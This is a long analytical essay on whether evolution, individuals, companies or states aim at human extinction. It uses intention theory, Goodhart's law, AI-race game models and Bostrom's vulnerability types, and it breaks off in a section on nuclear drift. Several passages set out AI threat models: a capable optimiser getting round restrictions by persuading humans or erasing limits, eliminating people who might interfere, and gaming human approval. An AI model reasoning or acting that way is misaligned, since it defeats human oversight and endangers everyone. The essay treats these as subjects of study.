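# Whether anything in human civilisation aims at human extinction: evolution, individuals, companies and states

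## What it means for a process to aim at something

For almost all of human history, the only threats of human extinction came from nature, chiefly from the impact of a very large asteroid or comet. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) dates the change to the middle of the twentieth century, when physicists set off the first atomic bomb and the United States and the Soviet Union began to build up their arsenals. Engineered pathogens and advanced AI have since joined nuclear weapons as possible causes. People design, fund and guard all of these things, yet hardly any of those people want everyone dead, which raises the question of why extinction is a real risk.

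People can want things, but philosophers dispute whether companies or governments can, and natural selection cannot. All of them still push the world in some directions rather than others. Deciding whether any of them aims at human extinction requires a way to distinguish the outcomes a process steers towards from those it merely causes.

### Steering with and without a mind

An optimisation process is anything that reliably moves the world towards a narrow set of outcomes, with or without a mind. *The ground of optimization*, an essay by Alex Flint, sets out a version of this idea with three parts: a small set of target states, a much larger set of starting points from which the system ends up in the target (the "basin of attraction"), and recovery when something disturbs the system on the way. Builders working on a house are an example, because if someone removes a wall overnight, they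 put up another the next day. Balls on a billiard table do not qualify, because moving one a few inches changes where they all come to rest.

Flint's simplest example is a short computer program that finds the square root of two. The program holds a guess, x, and measures its error as (x² − 2)², which is zero when x is the root. The slope of that error is 4x(x² − 2), and at each step the program subtracts a thousandth of the slope from x. From a guess of 1 the slope is −4, so the next guess is 1.004, and the guesses gradually rise towards 1.414. If somebody changes the guess to 3 halfway through, the slope becomes 84, the next guess is 2.916, and the guesses fall back towards the root. Flint includes every number the computer can store in the basin, but a negative guess settles on minus the square root of two, and a guess of 30 makes the program overshoot by more at every step without ever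 settling. These failures support the essay's point elsewhere that every such system has a limit beyond which it no longer recovers.

Flint defines death as a system being pushed past its own rim. An existential catastrophe is the same event for life on Earth. On this view, extinction can happen without being anybody's target. A target has to be a small set of states, and "no humans left" is an enormous one, since a planet without people could look countless different ways. A hard enough push from almost any direction could cause extinction, even if it came from a process that was steering towards something else. The push would have to be very hard, though, because humans number in the billions, live on every continent and rebuild after disasters.

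Gravity takes a ball to the bottom of a valley, but if someone builds a barrier halfway down, the ball stops there. A robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom would lift it over the barrier. Flint treats these two systems as points on a scale of robustness, but for the question of extinction it helps to name the difference. An outcome is an *aim* of a process if the process steers towards it and would try another route if the first were blocked. A *side effect* is an outcome that a process causes without steering towards it, whether or not anyone foresaw it. These are working definitions. Researchers still have no accepted formal account of what an optimising system is, as the research page *Defining optimization* acknowledges, and Flint's is broad enough that it would probably include a spreading infection.

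### Four layers

Such processes run at several levels of human life at once, which can be called layers. The lowest is evolution. Selection, in which variants that survive and spread replace those that do not, tends to produce bodies and behaviour that leave many copies of their genes. Individuals are the next layer. People's appetites come from evolution, but their goals vary far more than that origin would suggest. They also use contraception, enter monasteries and die for causes. Companies tend to produce profit and their own survival, and states tend to produce security and power for themselves. There are exceptions at every level. For example, some family firms care more about their town than about their profit margin, and Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948.

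The layers are nested, and each limits what the others can do. Companies consist of people with inherited fears and attachments, and they operate under laws that states make. States need the taxes and weapons that companies supply. The tightest limit is probably the one that markets place on firms. If a chief executive spends heavily on something customers won't pay for, her firm has higher costs than its rivals. Lenders and shareholders notice, and if she carries on, the firm shrinks, is sold or fails. The economist Armen Alchian pointed out in 1950 that this selection works whatever the managers intend. Firms that happen to make a profit stay in business, so an industry can look as if every firm were maximising profit even when many were guessing.

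The filter is imperfect among companies, because a monopoly or a patient owner can spend money on unprofitable things for a long time. It is even weaker among states, because very few have disappeared by conquest since 1945 and a badly run state can last for generations.

Companies and states also differ from the evolutionary layer because they can hold goals of their own. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that an organisation can be an agent in its own right when its procedures give it reasonably stable beliefs and goals and it acts on them. Such an organisation is a *group agent*, and its goals may differ from its members'.

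A group can reach a conclusion that most of its members reject, because of how their votes are combined. Suppose a court of three judges must find a man liable if he had a binding contract and broke it. The first judge thinks the contract was binding and that he broke its terms. The second thinks it was binding but that he kept to it. The third thinks he did what the contract forbade, but that it never bound him. Two of the three judges think the contract was binding, and two think he acted against its terms. If the rules tell the court to vote on each of these questions and follow the logic, it will find him liable, even though two of the three judges think he is not. A board of directors can get into the same position over a merger or a safety budget.

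Neither a market nor humanity is a group agent, because nothing in either one chooses a goal for the whole. Whether civilisation aims at extinction is therefore a question about the people, firms and governments within it, and about the selection that acts on them.

### Two bombers

For agents that make plans, philosophers have a more precise test than the blocked route. Michael Bratman (1987) treats an intention as part of a plan and identifies it by the role it then plays in the planner's thinking and conduct. His best-known illustration, reprinted in The Information Philosopher's *Double Effect*, has two wartime pilots who both hope to win by weakening the enemy. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school because the children's deaths will terrorise the population. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant and knows that the explosion will destroy the school next door. He has worried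 a good deal about the children and concluded that destroying the plant is worth it. Both pilots know beforehand that the children will die.

Roughley's *The Double Failure of ‘Double Effect’* sets out three tests from Bratman's theory for telling the pilots apart. Someone who intends a result works out how to bring it about, refuses to form plans that conflict with it, and tries to make it happen. Terror Bomber therefore has to find out when the children are in class. If headquarters proposes a troop movement that would lead the enemy to evacuate the school, he has to object because it would wreck his plan, while Strategic Bomber can be glad of it. If the children survive the bombing, Terror Bomber has failed and has a reason to go back, but Strategic Bomber can still fly home once the plant is burning.

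Trying again is the easiest of the three to observe from outside. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention Is Choice with Commitment*, turned Bratman's theory into formal logic. In their version, an agent with an intention keeps pursuing the goal until it achieves the goal, knows the goal is impossible, or no longer has the reason for pursuing it. By that standard, a planner who gives up after one failure, despite having other means and the same reasons as before, probably never had the intention.

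Roughley argues that Strategic Bomber's intention includes the children's deaths, because the pilot chose a package, the plant destroyed and the children dead, and intends it as a whole. Bratman would reply that the pilot has no disposition to kill the children if the two could be separated. To Roughley this shows only that the pilot would then drop the package for a better one. But Roughley still distinguishes between the parts. The pilot *aims* at whichever part gives him his reason for choosing the whole, and he *accepts* the rest. Similarly, Gill drinks several gins to get drunk, knowing that she risks an awful hangover. She has opted for that risk, but nobody would say she was aiming at the hangover.

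Rozeboom (2015), in *Side Effects and the Structure of Deliberation*, gets to a similar place by thinking about what a decision is for. A father cannot both attend a job interview and collect his child from school. He decides on the interview, and out of discomfort he treats the uncollected child as something he predicts rather than something he has decided. Rozeboom's point is that this man has not finished deciding. A rational decision has to take in the foreseen costs, or it leaves the person unsettled about what to do, even though his intention can be narrower than his decision. Rozeboom thinks that Bratman never properly explained why the intention should be narrower, and he offers an explanation of his own: while still deliberating, a person already assigns a purpose to each option, and the intention inherits that purpose. The three philosophers disagree about the machinery. All of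 them would say that Strategic Bomber does not aim at the deaths, and none would let him say that the deaths were no part of what he chose. (How much blame that leaves him with is a further question.)

The tests work less well when the harm is very close to the means. Delaney (2006), in *Two Cheers for "Closeness"*, discusses a case from the philosopher Mark Johnston. An enemy in an impregnable fortress sees the outside world only on screens, which show whether nuclear weapons have gone off over civilian targets. He will surrender if they have, so the other side explodes real weapons over real towns. Strictly speaking, the deaths do nothing to bring about the surrender, since the screens would have looked the same had the towns been empty. By Bratman's tests, the deaths are therefore a side effect, which seems wrong. Delaney suggests that a rational person cannot intend to detonate a nuclear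 weapon over inhabited houses without also intending to kill the inhabitants, because the two are too tightly linked. He concedes that no one has given a precise standard for "too tightly". The problem would be serious for a device that could only kill everyone, but it is less serious for a factory or laboratory whose owners can describe a future in which their plan succeeds and everybody lives.

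Bratman's tests also apply to group agents, and the evidence is often better for them than for an individual such as a pilot, whose deliberations are private. A ministry or a company leaves records of the problems it told its staff to solve, the proposals it turned down, and what it did after a failure.

### Processes that do not plan

Natural selection never deliberates, so Bratman's tests cannot identify any aim it might have. The philosopher Larry Wright proposed a substitute in his 1973 paper *Functions*. In his analysis, the function of a thing X is to do Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a result of X's being there. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping sound. Animals have hearts because their ancestors' hearts pumped blood. The thumping is useful to doctors, but it doesn't explain why hearts exist. For any process, then, we can ask whether it persisted because it has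 the effect in question.

Wright's test also works for organisations, including for practices that no one in them planned. If a factory pours untreated waste into a river, it kills fish and saves its owners money on treatment. The savings help the factory to undercut its competitors, which helps to keep the practice going, so saving money passes the test. Killing fish fails it because the dead fish do nothing to keep the practice going.

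Christopher Boorse raised a well-known counterexample to Wright's account in 1976. A hose in a laboratory springs a leak, and the gas knocks out the scientist who was about to mend it, so the leak persists. On Wright's account, the leak is there because it releases gas, so releasing gas would be its function, which nobody believes. Many later philosophers have responded by requiring a history of selection for something to have a function, in which things with the effect outlasted rivals without it. A single leaking hose has no such history. Boorse's example is also relevant to catastrophic risk because it shows that a hazard can last by disabling the people who would have removed it, without anyone or anything having aimed at that.

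Having a function in Wright's sense is not enough for having an aim, because his test does not cover what happens when the first route to a result is blocked. For evolution, we can often check this. When doctors treat an infection with an antibiotic, resistant bacteria can eventually spread, and the same may happen when they switch to a second drug. Gene copying then resumes by another route, although no bacterium looked for one, so it passes this stricter test as well as Wright's. It is far more doubtful whether the death of a whole population could ever pass either test.

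### What aiming at the end of a species looks like

Smallpox is the only human disease that people have deliberately eradicated. The variola virus causes smallpox, and the severe form of the disease killed roughly three in ten of those who caught it. The member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) committed to eradication in 1959, but progress was slow until the WHO launched an intensified programme in 1967.

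The smallpox programme originally planned mass vaccination of at least four people in five. In crowded parts of South Asia, the disease kept spreading even where coverage was high. William Foege and his colleagues had already tried a different method in eastern Nigeria at the end of 1966, when they were short of vaccine and used what they had around the known cases. It showed promise, and the programme made it its main method. Search teams looked for every case, isolated the patients and vaccinated the people around them. In India, health workers went from house to house with a picture of a child with smallpox, asking whether anyone had seen a rash like it, and the programme paid rewards for reports that proved correct.

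The smallpox eradication campaign had some serious setbacks. What is now Bangladesh seemed to be free of the disease in 1970, but after the 1971 war some of the refugees returning from camps in India brought the virus back, and the teams had to start again. The last natural case of the severe form occurred there in 1975, in a young girl named Rahima Banu. The last natural case of any form occurred in Somalia in October 1977, in a hospital cook named Ali Maow Maalin. Investigators kept searching for cases for about two more years, and in 1980 the WHO's member states declared the disease eradicated.

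The smallpox eradication campaign meets all of Bratman's tests. Its staff reasoned constantly about means, down to details such as the picture cards. They gave up the usual public health objective of keeping a disease at a low level, because it conflicted with eliminating every case. They tried again after each failure, and changed methods when mass vaccination stalled. The campaign also meets Cohen and Levesque's condition for stopping, since countries ended routine smallpox vaccination once the goal was met.

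Even so, the virus still exists. Two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, hold stocks of it, and governments have repeatedly put off a decision to destroy them. The campaign aimed to end the disease, and removing the virus from the human population was the means. Once the virus no longer made anyone ill, the drive to eliminate it weakened. So the best example of a deliberate extinction is incomplete, and the campaign had an unusually easy target. The virus had no animal host, gave most of its victims a visible rash, and could not plan against the campaign.

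An organisation that aimed at human extinction would have to act in much the same way, though humans are far more resourceful targets. It would put as much effort into killing the people of the last fishing village as into killing the first million people, and it would keep pursuing any survivors, whereas a process that caused extinction as a side effect would not pursue them.

### Collapse, and harm that no one intends

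Whether anyone survives also separates extinction from collapse, in which institutions fail and a great many people die but some live on. Bostrom similarly distinguishes "endurable" disasters, from which the victims can recover, from "terminal" ones, which annihilate or permanently cripple them. His category of existential risk is wider than extinction, because it includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose most of their potential. He wrote that an all-out nuclear war might not kill everyone, that its climatic effects were poorly understood, and that survivors reduced to stone-age conditions might or might not be harder to wipe out than other animals. A collapse could therefore lead to extinction, but only if something further happens, and a government that plans to destroy an enemy's society has not thereby planned human extinction.

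Unintended harm comes in degrees, which criminal law distinguishes. The US Model Penal Code, which Roughley discusses, recognises four kinds of culpability: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Purpose covers results that a person means to bring about, which for extinction would be omnicide, the deliberate killing of all human beings. Knowledge covers results that a person does not seek but regards as practically certain, like the deaths that Strategic Bomber expects. Hardly anyone would go ahead with a project they were practically certain would kill them and their children. Recklessness means consciously taking a serious and unjustified risk, and negligence means failing to notice a risk that one ought to have noticed.

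Most debate about extinction concerns harm that somebody foresees as possible. In an early case, the first atomic test went ahead although some of those involved worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that the explosion could not have done this. Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk, reasoning that people have to act on what they know at the time.

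His list also includes dangers that nobody has thought of yet. Chlorofluorocarbons were once such a danger. Chemists introduced these gases around 1930 as a safe replacement for poisonous refrigerants, with no idea that they could damage the ozone layer. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out in 1974 that they could. When manufacturers kept selling the gases after that, the possible harm was no longer unforeseen.

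## The view that extinction would be a side effect of other goals

According to the side-effect view, people, firms and governments would cause human extinction by pursuing ordinary goals, without any of them seeking it. Companies damaged the ozone layer in this way when they went on selling chlorofluorocarbons for refrigerators and spray cans after 1974. They wanted the income, and none wanted a thinner ozone layer, which their managers had to live under like everyone else. Economists call this kind of harm an *externality* because it falls on people other than those whose decisions cause it.

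Proponents of this view have to explain why a process that is indifferent to human survival would endanger it rather than have no effect on it, and why people, who care a great deal about surviving, would go along with the process.

### Neglected variables

An optimiser tends to use up whatever its goal leaves out. Suppose the manager of a chemical plant has 10 units of effort to divide between output, x, and safety, y, and the plant's value to its owners and neighbours is x times y. The best split is 5 and 5, which gives 25. A manager whose bonus depends on output alone will put all 10 units into output, and the plant will be worth 10 × 0 = 0. She has nothing against safety, but any effort she put into it would reduce her bonus.

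The damage is hard to see at first because output and value rise together. If she starts with 1 unit on output and 9 on safety, the value is 9, and each unit she moves to output raises it until she reaches the even split. Moving the next five units lowers the value to 24, 21, 16, 9 and finally 0, while her output figures keep improving at the same rate.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general version of this result. In their model, a person wants more of each of several attributes of the world. A machine acts for that person, but its objective includes only some of those attributes. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The machine keeps raising its score as far as it can. If it ever settles, every attribute left out of its objective will be at its lowest possible level. Otherwise the machine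 could reduce one of those attributes further, spend the freed resources on an attribute its objective does include, and score higher. This reasoning does not depend on the optimiser being a machine.

The lowest possible level of an attribute may be tolerable, so the paper's main theorem states when the result is a disaster. The person's welfare falls below any given level if at least one attribute missing from the objective can fall far enough, and if pushing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. Formally, the second condition requires the set of feasible states worth at least a given amount to be compact. The converse also holds, so without this property some incomplete objectives do no such harm. Diminishing returns, together with some technical assumptions, are enough to meet the second condition.

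The paper's example is a website that ranks posts. Its designers value the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Users have limited attention, so in the model the squares of the four amounts can add up to no more than 100. The best mix is 5 of each, worth 20. If the objective is the sum of revenue and engagement alone, the site ends up with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, worth about 14. The loss is real but hardly catastrophic, and it goes no further because pushing diversity and well-being below zero would free no more attention.

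The lowest possible level of human survival is extinction, which almost anyone would call catastrophic. Whether the theorem applies to human survival depends mostly on its assumption about resources, which holds only if keeping people alive uses resources the optimiser could use elsewhere. This is usually false for a company with human staff and customers, because it needs them alive to work and buy. The result matters more for an optimiser that could do without people. It also matters for slow damage to things people need, such as a stable climate, because a company can do such damage for decades without losing customers.

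The manager's bonus illustrates Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. The harm depends on what produces the extreme scores. A university might admit students by an exam and keep raising the pass mark. If the highest marks come from brilliant students, the policy works. If they come from cheats of average ability, it stops selecting for talent, and if the cheats are weaker than average, each rise in the pass mark makes the intake worse. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) calls the effect "benign" when the true goal still reaches its maximum although the measure becomes less informative, and "strong" when optimising the measure drives the goal to its minimum. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), optimisation stays useful if extreme values are more common in the goal itself, but can become harmful without limit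 if they are more common in the gap between goal and measure. An incomplete goal is therefore not enough to predict ruin, even when it is strongly optimised.

In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovařík, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) use the name "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law" for the strongest form of this view, the hypothesis that almost any goal, pursued to the extreme, would end in human extinction. They take no position on whether it is true. The hypothesis concerns only the limit of extreme optimisation, which may be unattainable, and they do not estimate how much optimisation would be dangerous.

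The argument that Kovařík and colleagues examine begins with the difficulty of defining ideas such as "happy" or "alive" without leaving gaps. An optimiser with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to rearrange the surroundings people depend on, because almost anything can serve as raw material. Restrictions fail against a sufficiently capable system. For example, a robot told to stay inside a chalk circle can persuade a human to act for it, build a second robot or rub out the chalk. Kovařík and colleagues doubt that anyone can currently check this argument, because an experiment might require building the dangerous system, and a mathematical model with all the relevant features may be too complicated to solve.

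One part of the argument does not fit the side-effect view. People would object to having their surroundings dismantled, so a powerful system might wipe them out first to prevent interference. Their deaths would be a means to its goal, so by Bratman's tests the system would intend them, and it would have a reason to pursue survivors for as long as they could get in its way. Even a system with no ultimate interest in human death could therefore resemble Terror Bomber more than Strategic Bomber.

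### The competitive trap

Most people want to go on living, so neglect alone cannot explain why they would risk their own survival, but competition might. In a *competitive trap*, the choice that is best for each party leaves them all worse off when everyone makes it.

Suppose two rivals, A and B, are developing a powerful technology, and each can work fast or carefully. If only one works fast, it wins a prize worth 100 and the other gets nothing. If they work at the same speed, each gets 50. Each rival that works fast adds 5 percentage points to the chance of human extinction. Extinction would be a loss of 200 for each of them.

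If both are careful, each gets 50 with no risk. If only A is fast, A has a 95 per cent chance of gaining 100 and a 5 per cent chance of losing 200, so its expected payoff is 95 − 10 = 85. B gains nothing in the good case and has the same 5 per cent chance of losing 200, so its expected payoff is −10. If both are fast, each has a 90 per cent chance of gaining 50 and a 10 per cent chance of losing 200, so each expects 45 − 20 = 25.

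| Expected payoff to A | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 50 | −10 |
| A is fast | 85 | 25 |

A gains 35 by being fast whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both race. Each expects 25 when it could have had 50, and the world runs a 10 per cent risk of extinction that neither wanted.

A large enough loss from extinction would stop the rivals from racing. If each rival would lose L, being fast against a careful rival is better as long as 95 − 0.05L is more than 50. Against a fast rival, it is better as long as 45 − 0.1L is more than −0.05L. Both conditions reduce to L < 900, so a rival's own loss from extinction has to be more than nine times the prize before being careful is better. When the loss is between 450 and 900, both rivals expect the race to leave them worse off than if there had been no prize, but neither can do better by slowing down alone. These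 figures include only what A and B would lose themselves and leave out the deaths of some eight billion other people, which are an externality.

Racing does not always leave the competitors worse off. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which the unsafe move always earns more within a round, and two players who both make it earn more than two who both play safe. They would be right to race if there were no danger at the end. Over a whole game, two consistently safe players expect 59 points each. Two consistently unsafe players expect 68 each, multiplied by the chance that they do not lose everything to the accumulated risk. Racing is therefore worse for the pair once that risk passes about 13 per cent. However, each player in this game bears only its own risk, whereas in the example of A and B each also endangers the other.

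### When a shared loss cancels out

A and B would stop racing if they had enough to lose. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that in some races no loss is large enough. His two players are close to deploying artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all the cognitive work people can do. Whoever deploys it first, the leader, pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe and produces a benefit V, of which the other player, the follower, receives a share S. With probability 1 − π it is unsafe, and both players suffer a loss D. Their expected payoffs are:

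Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss, (1 − π)D, is the same whether a player leads or follows, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. Leading has the larger payoff once V exceeds I / ((1 − 2S)π), however bad the catastrophe would be. But the leader's payoff is positive only if V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π). Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", where players rush to deploy something that they expect to leave them worse off.

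Suppose the system has a 90 per cent chance of being safe, deployment costs 9, each player loses 900 in a catastrophe and the follower gets no share. Players will then race to deploy any system worth more than 10, although the leader expects to gain only if it is worth more than 110. If it is worth 60, the leader expects −45 and the follower −90, so each player would still choose to lead. Doubling the loss from a catastrophe raises the threshold for an expected gain from 110 to 210 but leaves the threshold for racing at 10, which widens the suicide region.

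Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, in which a state prevents an attack by threatening unacceptable retaliation. A state that refrains from a first strike in a stand-off can expect to survive, so the loss from a nuclear war counts only against attacking, and a greater loss makes an attack less attractive. In the AI race, fear can make matters worse, because the players who fear a catastrophe most can have the strongest reason to hurry. If a player believes that its own system has a 90 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 85 per cent, leading is worth an extra 45 when the loss is 900, and the extra amount grows with the loss.

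The cancellation depends on what a player expects to happen if it holds back. Tan assumes that the rival will deploy anyway, so waiting changes who wins but not anyone's chance of survival. A and B were different because either could remove 5 percentage points of risk by slowing down. Tan answers that his model describes a race already under way. He acknowledges that in a RAND Corporation model of the choice before the race begins, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, cooperation can be stable once the harm from failure exceeds the advantage of being first.

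Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also find that self-interest can favour restraint. In their model, two states each decide whether to pause or race, and racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. If the states think the harm from a catastrophe would be small compared with the gains from winning, both race. If they think the harm would be large enough, both pause. In between, in some cases both would like to pause together but neither trusts the other to do it, and in others the leading state pauses while the one behind keeps racing in the hope of overtaking it.

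Timing matters more in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which models two firms that can change speed at any moment. A safety threshold rises steadily, and disaster is possible whenever the more advanced firm is above it. The firms are selfish, in that a disaster costs them only their future profits. They race when the risk is low, but when it is high, racing is no longer stable and the leading firm has a reason to stop until the threshold catches up. At intermediate levels of risk, either racing or restraint can be stable. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress, because a firm that starts racing can build a longer lead before its rival responds.

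A shared loss therefore weakens the incentive to be careful, but removes that incentive only if holding back makes no difference to the risk. A risk may be too low to slow anybody down and still add up over repeated races. If each of a hundred independent races carried a 1 per cent chance of extinction, the overall chance would be about 63 per cent.

### Which dangers need malice

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom sorts the ways a new technology could devastate civilisation into four types. He assumes a world much like today's, in which police cannot reliably stop every small group, no authority can reliably make states cooperate, and people have a wide range of motives.

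A Type-1 vulnerability exists when mass destruction becomes too easy. Bostrom imagines a world where anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. Most people would never do it, but some would, and if there were enough of them, cities would be destroyed. This is the only type of vulnerability that requires anyone to have unusual motives, and even here the people who invent and sell the technology may be decent people.

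In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors have ordinary reasons to do something enormously destructive. If either superpower could have destroyed the other's nuclear weapons in a surprise attack, fear alone might have driven one of them to strike first. In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many actors each do slight damage. Bostrom imagines a climate so sensitive to greenhouse gases that the world warms by 15 or 20 degrees instead of about 3. Drivers and farmers in that world could together wreck civilisation without any of them wanting to.

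Type 0 is the most accidental type, because the technology has a hidden danger and people would have gone ahead with it even if they had all cooperated. In 1954, American scientists expected a new thermonuclear bomb to yield 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in it would not contribute. If a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, a similar mistake before the first atomic test might have killed everyone. But Bostrom doubts that this would have been a clear Type-0 case. If the scientists had calculated a 1 per cent chance of ignition and needed ten more years to settle the question, they might have tested the bomb anyway for fear that Germany would get there first. They would then have been in a Type 2a situation, close to that of A and B.

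Only one of the four types thus requires malice. But Bostrom's threshold for devastation is well below extinction. It is the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop in global output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Several of these disasters would also remove some of their own causes. If warming destroyed most industry, emissions would fall, though the gases already in the air would go on heating the planet. The typology gives good support to the claim that ordinary motives could wreck civilisation, but weaker support to the claim that they could cause extinction.

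### Moloch and Darwinian demons

*Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014) and Zvi's *Moloch Hasn't Won* both try to describe what all these traps have in common. Alexander argues that people competing to maximise one thing keep getting chances to sacrifice some other value for it. Those who do so pull ahead and the rest have to copy them, so over time everyone loses that value. One of his examples, which Zvi includes in a list of fourteen, is about fishermen who would all benefit from using filters but cannot punish those who refuse. Spare resources, physical limits and coordination limit these traps, but Alexander expects technology to weaken all three.

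Alexander names the system after Moloch, an ancient god associated with child sacrifice and the villain of a poem by Allen Ginsberg. In a passage that Moontower Meta's *Notes From Moloch* reproduces, he explains that imagining the system as an agent makes it easier to see how little it resembles one. He does not mean that something wants the damage. Nobody is in charge of the system, and everyone in it may hate the result.

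In *Darwinian Traps and Existential Risks*, Rönn uses the term "Darwinian demons" for selection pressures that reward short-sighted behaviour and so cause widespread harm over time. He finds them wherever there is variation, selection and some way of passing on what succeeds. His examples include cancer cells that multiply until they kill the body, companies that commit fraud to meet financial targets, and researchers who falsify results to publish more. He also argues that where resources are limited, optimising for one thing while being indifferent to another means working against the second by default. A firm that makes an excellent sponge but considers only its profit may harm its workers and the environment without intending to. His general claim is too strong, because goals sometimes support each other. A firm may earn more by treating its staff well, in which case its indifference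 to their welfare does them no harm.

Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that Alexander assumes complete selfishness, and that people who are only 95 per cent selfish could escape his traps. Much less altruism might be enough to prevent extinction. Suppose each of the eight billion other people would also lose 200 if humanity died out. A would then stop racing if it gave a stranger's loss even one two-billionth of the weight it gives its own. Altruism of this kind makes no difference in Tan's basic model if strangers face the same danger whichever player leads, because concern for them then cancels out too.

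### The species that people have already ended

The Red List of the International Union for Conservation of Nature, the standard register of threatened species, records roughly 900 species as extinct since 1500. Human activity caused or hastened most of those extinctions. The true number of extinctions is certainly higher, because biologists have never assessed the great majority of species.

There are few clear cases of deliberate extermination. The best example is probably the Guadalupe caracara, a bird of prey that goat herders on a Mexican island shot and poisoned until it disappeared around 1900. Settlers in the Falkland Islands did much the same to the local wolf, which they blamed for killing sheep. The thylacine, or Tasmanian tiger, is a more doubtful case. Tasmania's government paid bounties on more than 2,000 of them between 1888 and 1909, but it did so to protect sheep. In 1936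 it gave the species legal protection, about two months before the last known animal died in a zoo.

Far more often, people have driven species extinct while pursuing other goals. Hunters killed passenger pigeons to sell as food, and the species went from billions of birds in the nineteenth century to none in 1914. In 1977, officials on the Polynesian island of Moorea released a predatory snail to control the giant African snail, which was eating crops. The predator ate the native tree snails instead. This and similar releases on neighbouring islands wiped out dozens of native species, while the giant African snail survived.

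These examples show that indifference can wipe out a species, and they suggest that this is more likely when the cause can continue without its victims. Hunters often give up on an animal once it is too rare to hunt profitably. The brown tree snake, which reached Guam as a stowaway around the end of the Second World War, could live on lizards while it wiped out most of the island's native forest birds. That difference is a reason to worry more about a self-spreading pathogen or a machine that can maintain itself than about an industry that needs customers.

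The comparison with humans has an obvious weakness, because these species did not make the decisions that wiped them out. The people who decide about dangerous technologies would die along with everyone else, and they can notice the danger, argue about it and change course. Bostrom notes that no human civilisation seems to have been destroyed by its own inventions. European ships and weapons devastated the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia, and better technology probably helped *Homo sapiens* to displace the Neanderthals and Denisovans, but those victims also had little say in the decisions that destroyed them. The analogy would fit better if AI systems ever made the important decisions instead of humans.

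The Grand Banks cod fishery, another of Rönn's examples, is a better test, because the people who did the damage were also harmed by it. Each crew gained by catching more, whatever the others did, and the stock collapsed. Canada closed the fishery in 1992, and tens of thousands of people lost their jobs. People can therefore destroy something they depend on without anyone wanting to. But these people survived, and the government could step in once the damage was plain. Extinction would leave nobody to step in, so any correction has to come earlier.

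### Changing the incentives

If extinction would be a by-product of things people gain from doing, then finding and stopping villains will not prevent it. Rönn wants to move attention from "bad apples" to the conditions that keep producing them, and the models suggest two ways to change those conditions. A and B each gain 35 by being fast, so a penalty of more than 35 for working fast would make both of them careful. Sharing the prize would also work, because if a lone winner had to hand over 37 of its 100, neither would gain by being fast, whatever its rival did.

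Tan proposes both remedies. A developer would have to deposit money before deploying a system and would forfeit it for deploying without an independent safety certificate, whether or not any harm followed. The penalty has to come before any harm, since nobody could collect damages after an extinction. In his model, making a leader as cautious as society would wish requires a liability of twice each player's loss from the catastrophe, which he admits no company or state could post. Smaller deposits would still narrow the suicide region. An agreement to share the winnings equally would eliminate it, provided the follower could trust the leader to honour the agreement after gaining such an advantage. He is more doubtful about inspection on its own. It eases competition early in a race, but a player who learns that its rival is about to win may deploy an unsafe system at once.

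Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend addressing neglected variables by revising the goal as the world changes. In their model, people can guarantee an improvement by repeatedly telling the machine to work on whatever they care about most at that moment. This requires that the machine waste nothing, change the world slowly enough for people to react, and leave them able to change its instructions. Kovařík and colleagues point out that the revisions can themselves become a target if a system learns to maximise people's approval instead of their welfare.

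Countries have changed incentives on a global scale at least once. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 committed its members to cutting production of chlorofluorocarbons and restricted trade in the gases with countries that stayed outside. Those countries stood to lose suppliers and customers, and eventually every UN member state joined. The negotiators had some luck, since a few companies made most of the gases and could earn money from the substitutes.

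## The view that competition itself pushes towards extinction

Some writers think that a civilisation whose members compete heads towards extinction by default, even if none of them wants it, and survives only while something strong enough counteracts that tendency. This is a stronger claim than that ordinary goals could cause extinction by accident. If these writers are right, removing one danger would only change which danger came next.

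### Drifting into nuclear war

The American sociologist C. Wright Mills made an early version of this claim in *The Causes of World War Three* (1958). He thought that the United States and the Soviet Union were drifting towards nuclear war through decisions that each looked sensible. In a passage the Independent Institute reprinted, he describes politicians who are all expert in practical next steps that together push towards war. He called their outlook "crackpot realism". A longer extract, in Fabius Maximus' *A great sociologist explains the logic of our wars* (2015), includes his explanation of its appeal, which is that taking one short step at a time suits people with modest goals as long as events are generally drifting somewhere good. Reviewing the book for Harvard's student newspaper in *Drifting Quickly Toward World War III*, Nelson (1958) found most of Mills's propositions so obvious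 that he was surprised nobody had written it earlier.

The English historian E. P. Thompson turned the idea into a theory in *Notes on Exterminism, the Last Stage of Civilization* (1980). He quotes the socialist writer Peter Sedgwick, who had argued that the danger of war did not come from conscious planning. If it did, Sedgwick reasoned, everyone could sleep safely, because ruling classes would hardly plot their own annihilation. Thompson called the danger "exterminism", meaning the features of a society's economy, politics and ideology that push it towards the extermination of multitudes. He explicitly did not mean that its leaders intended this.

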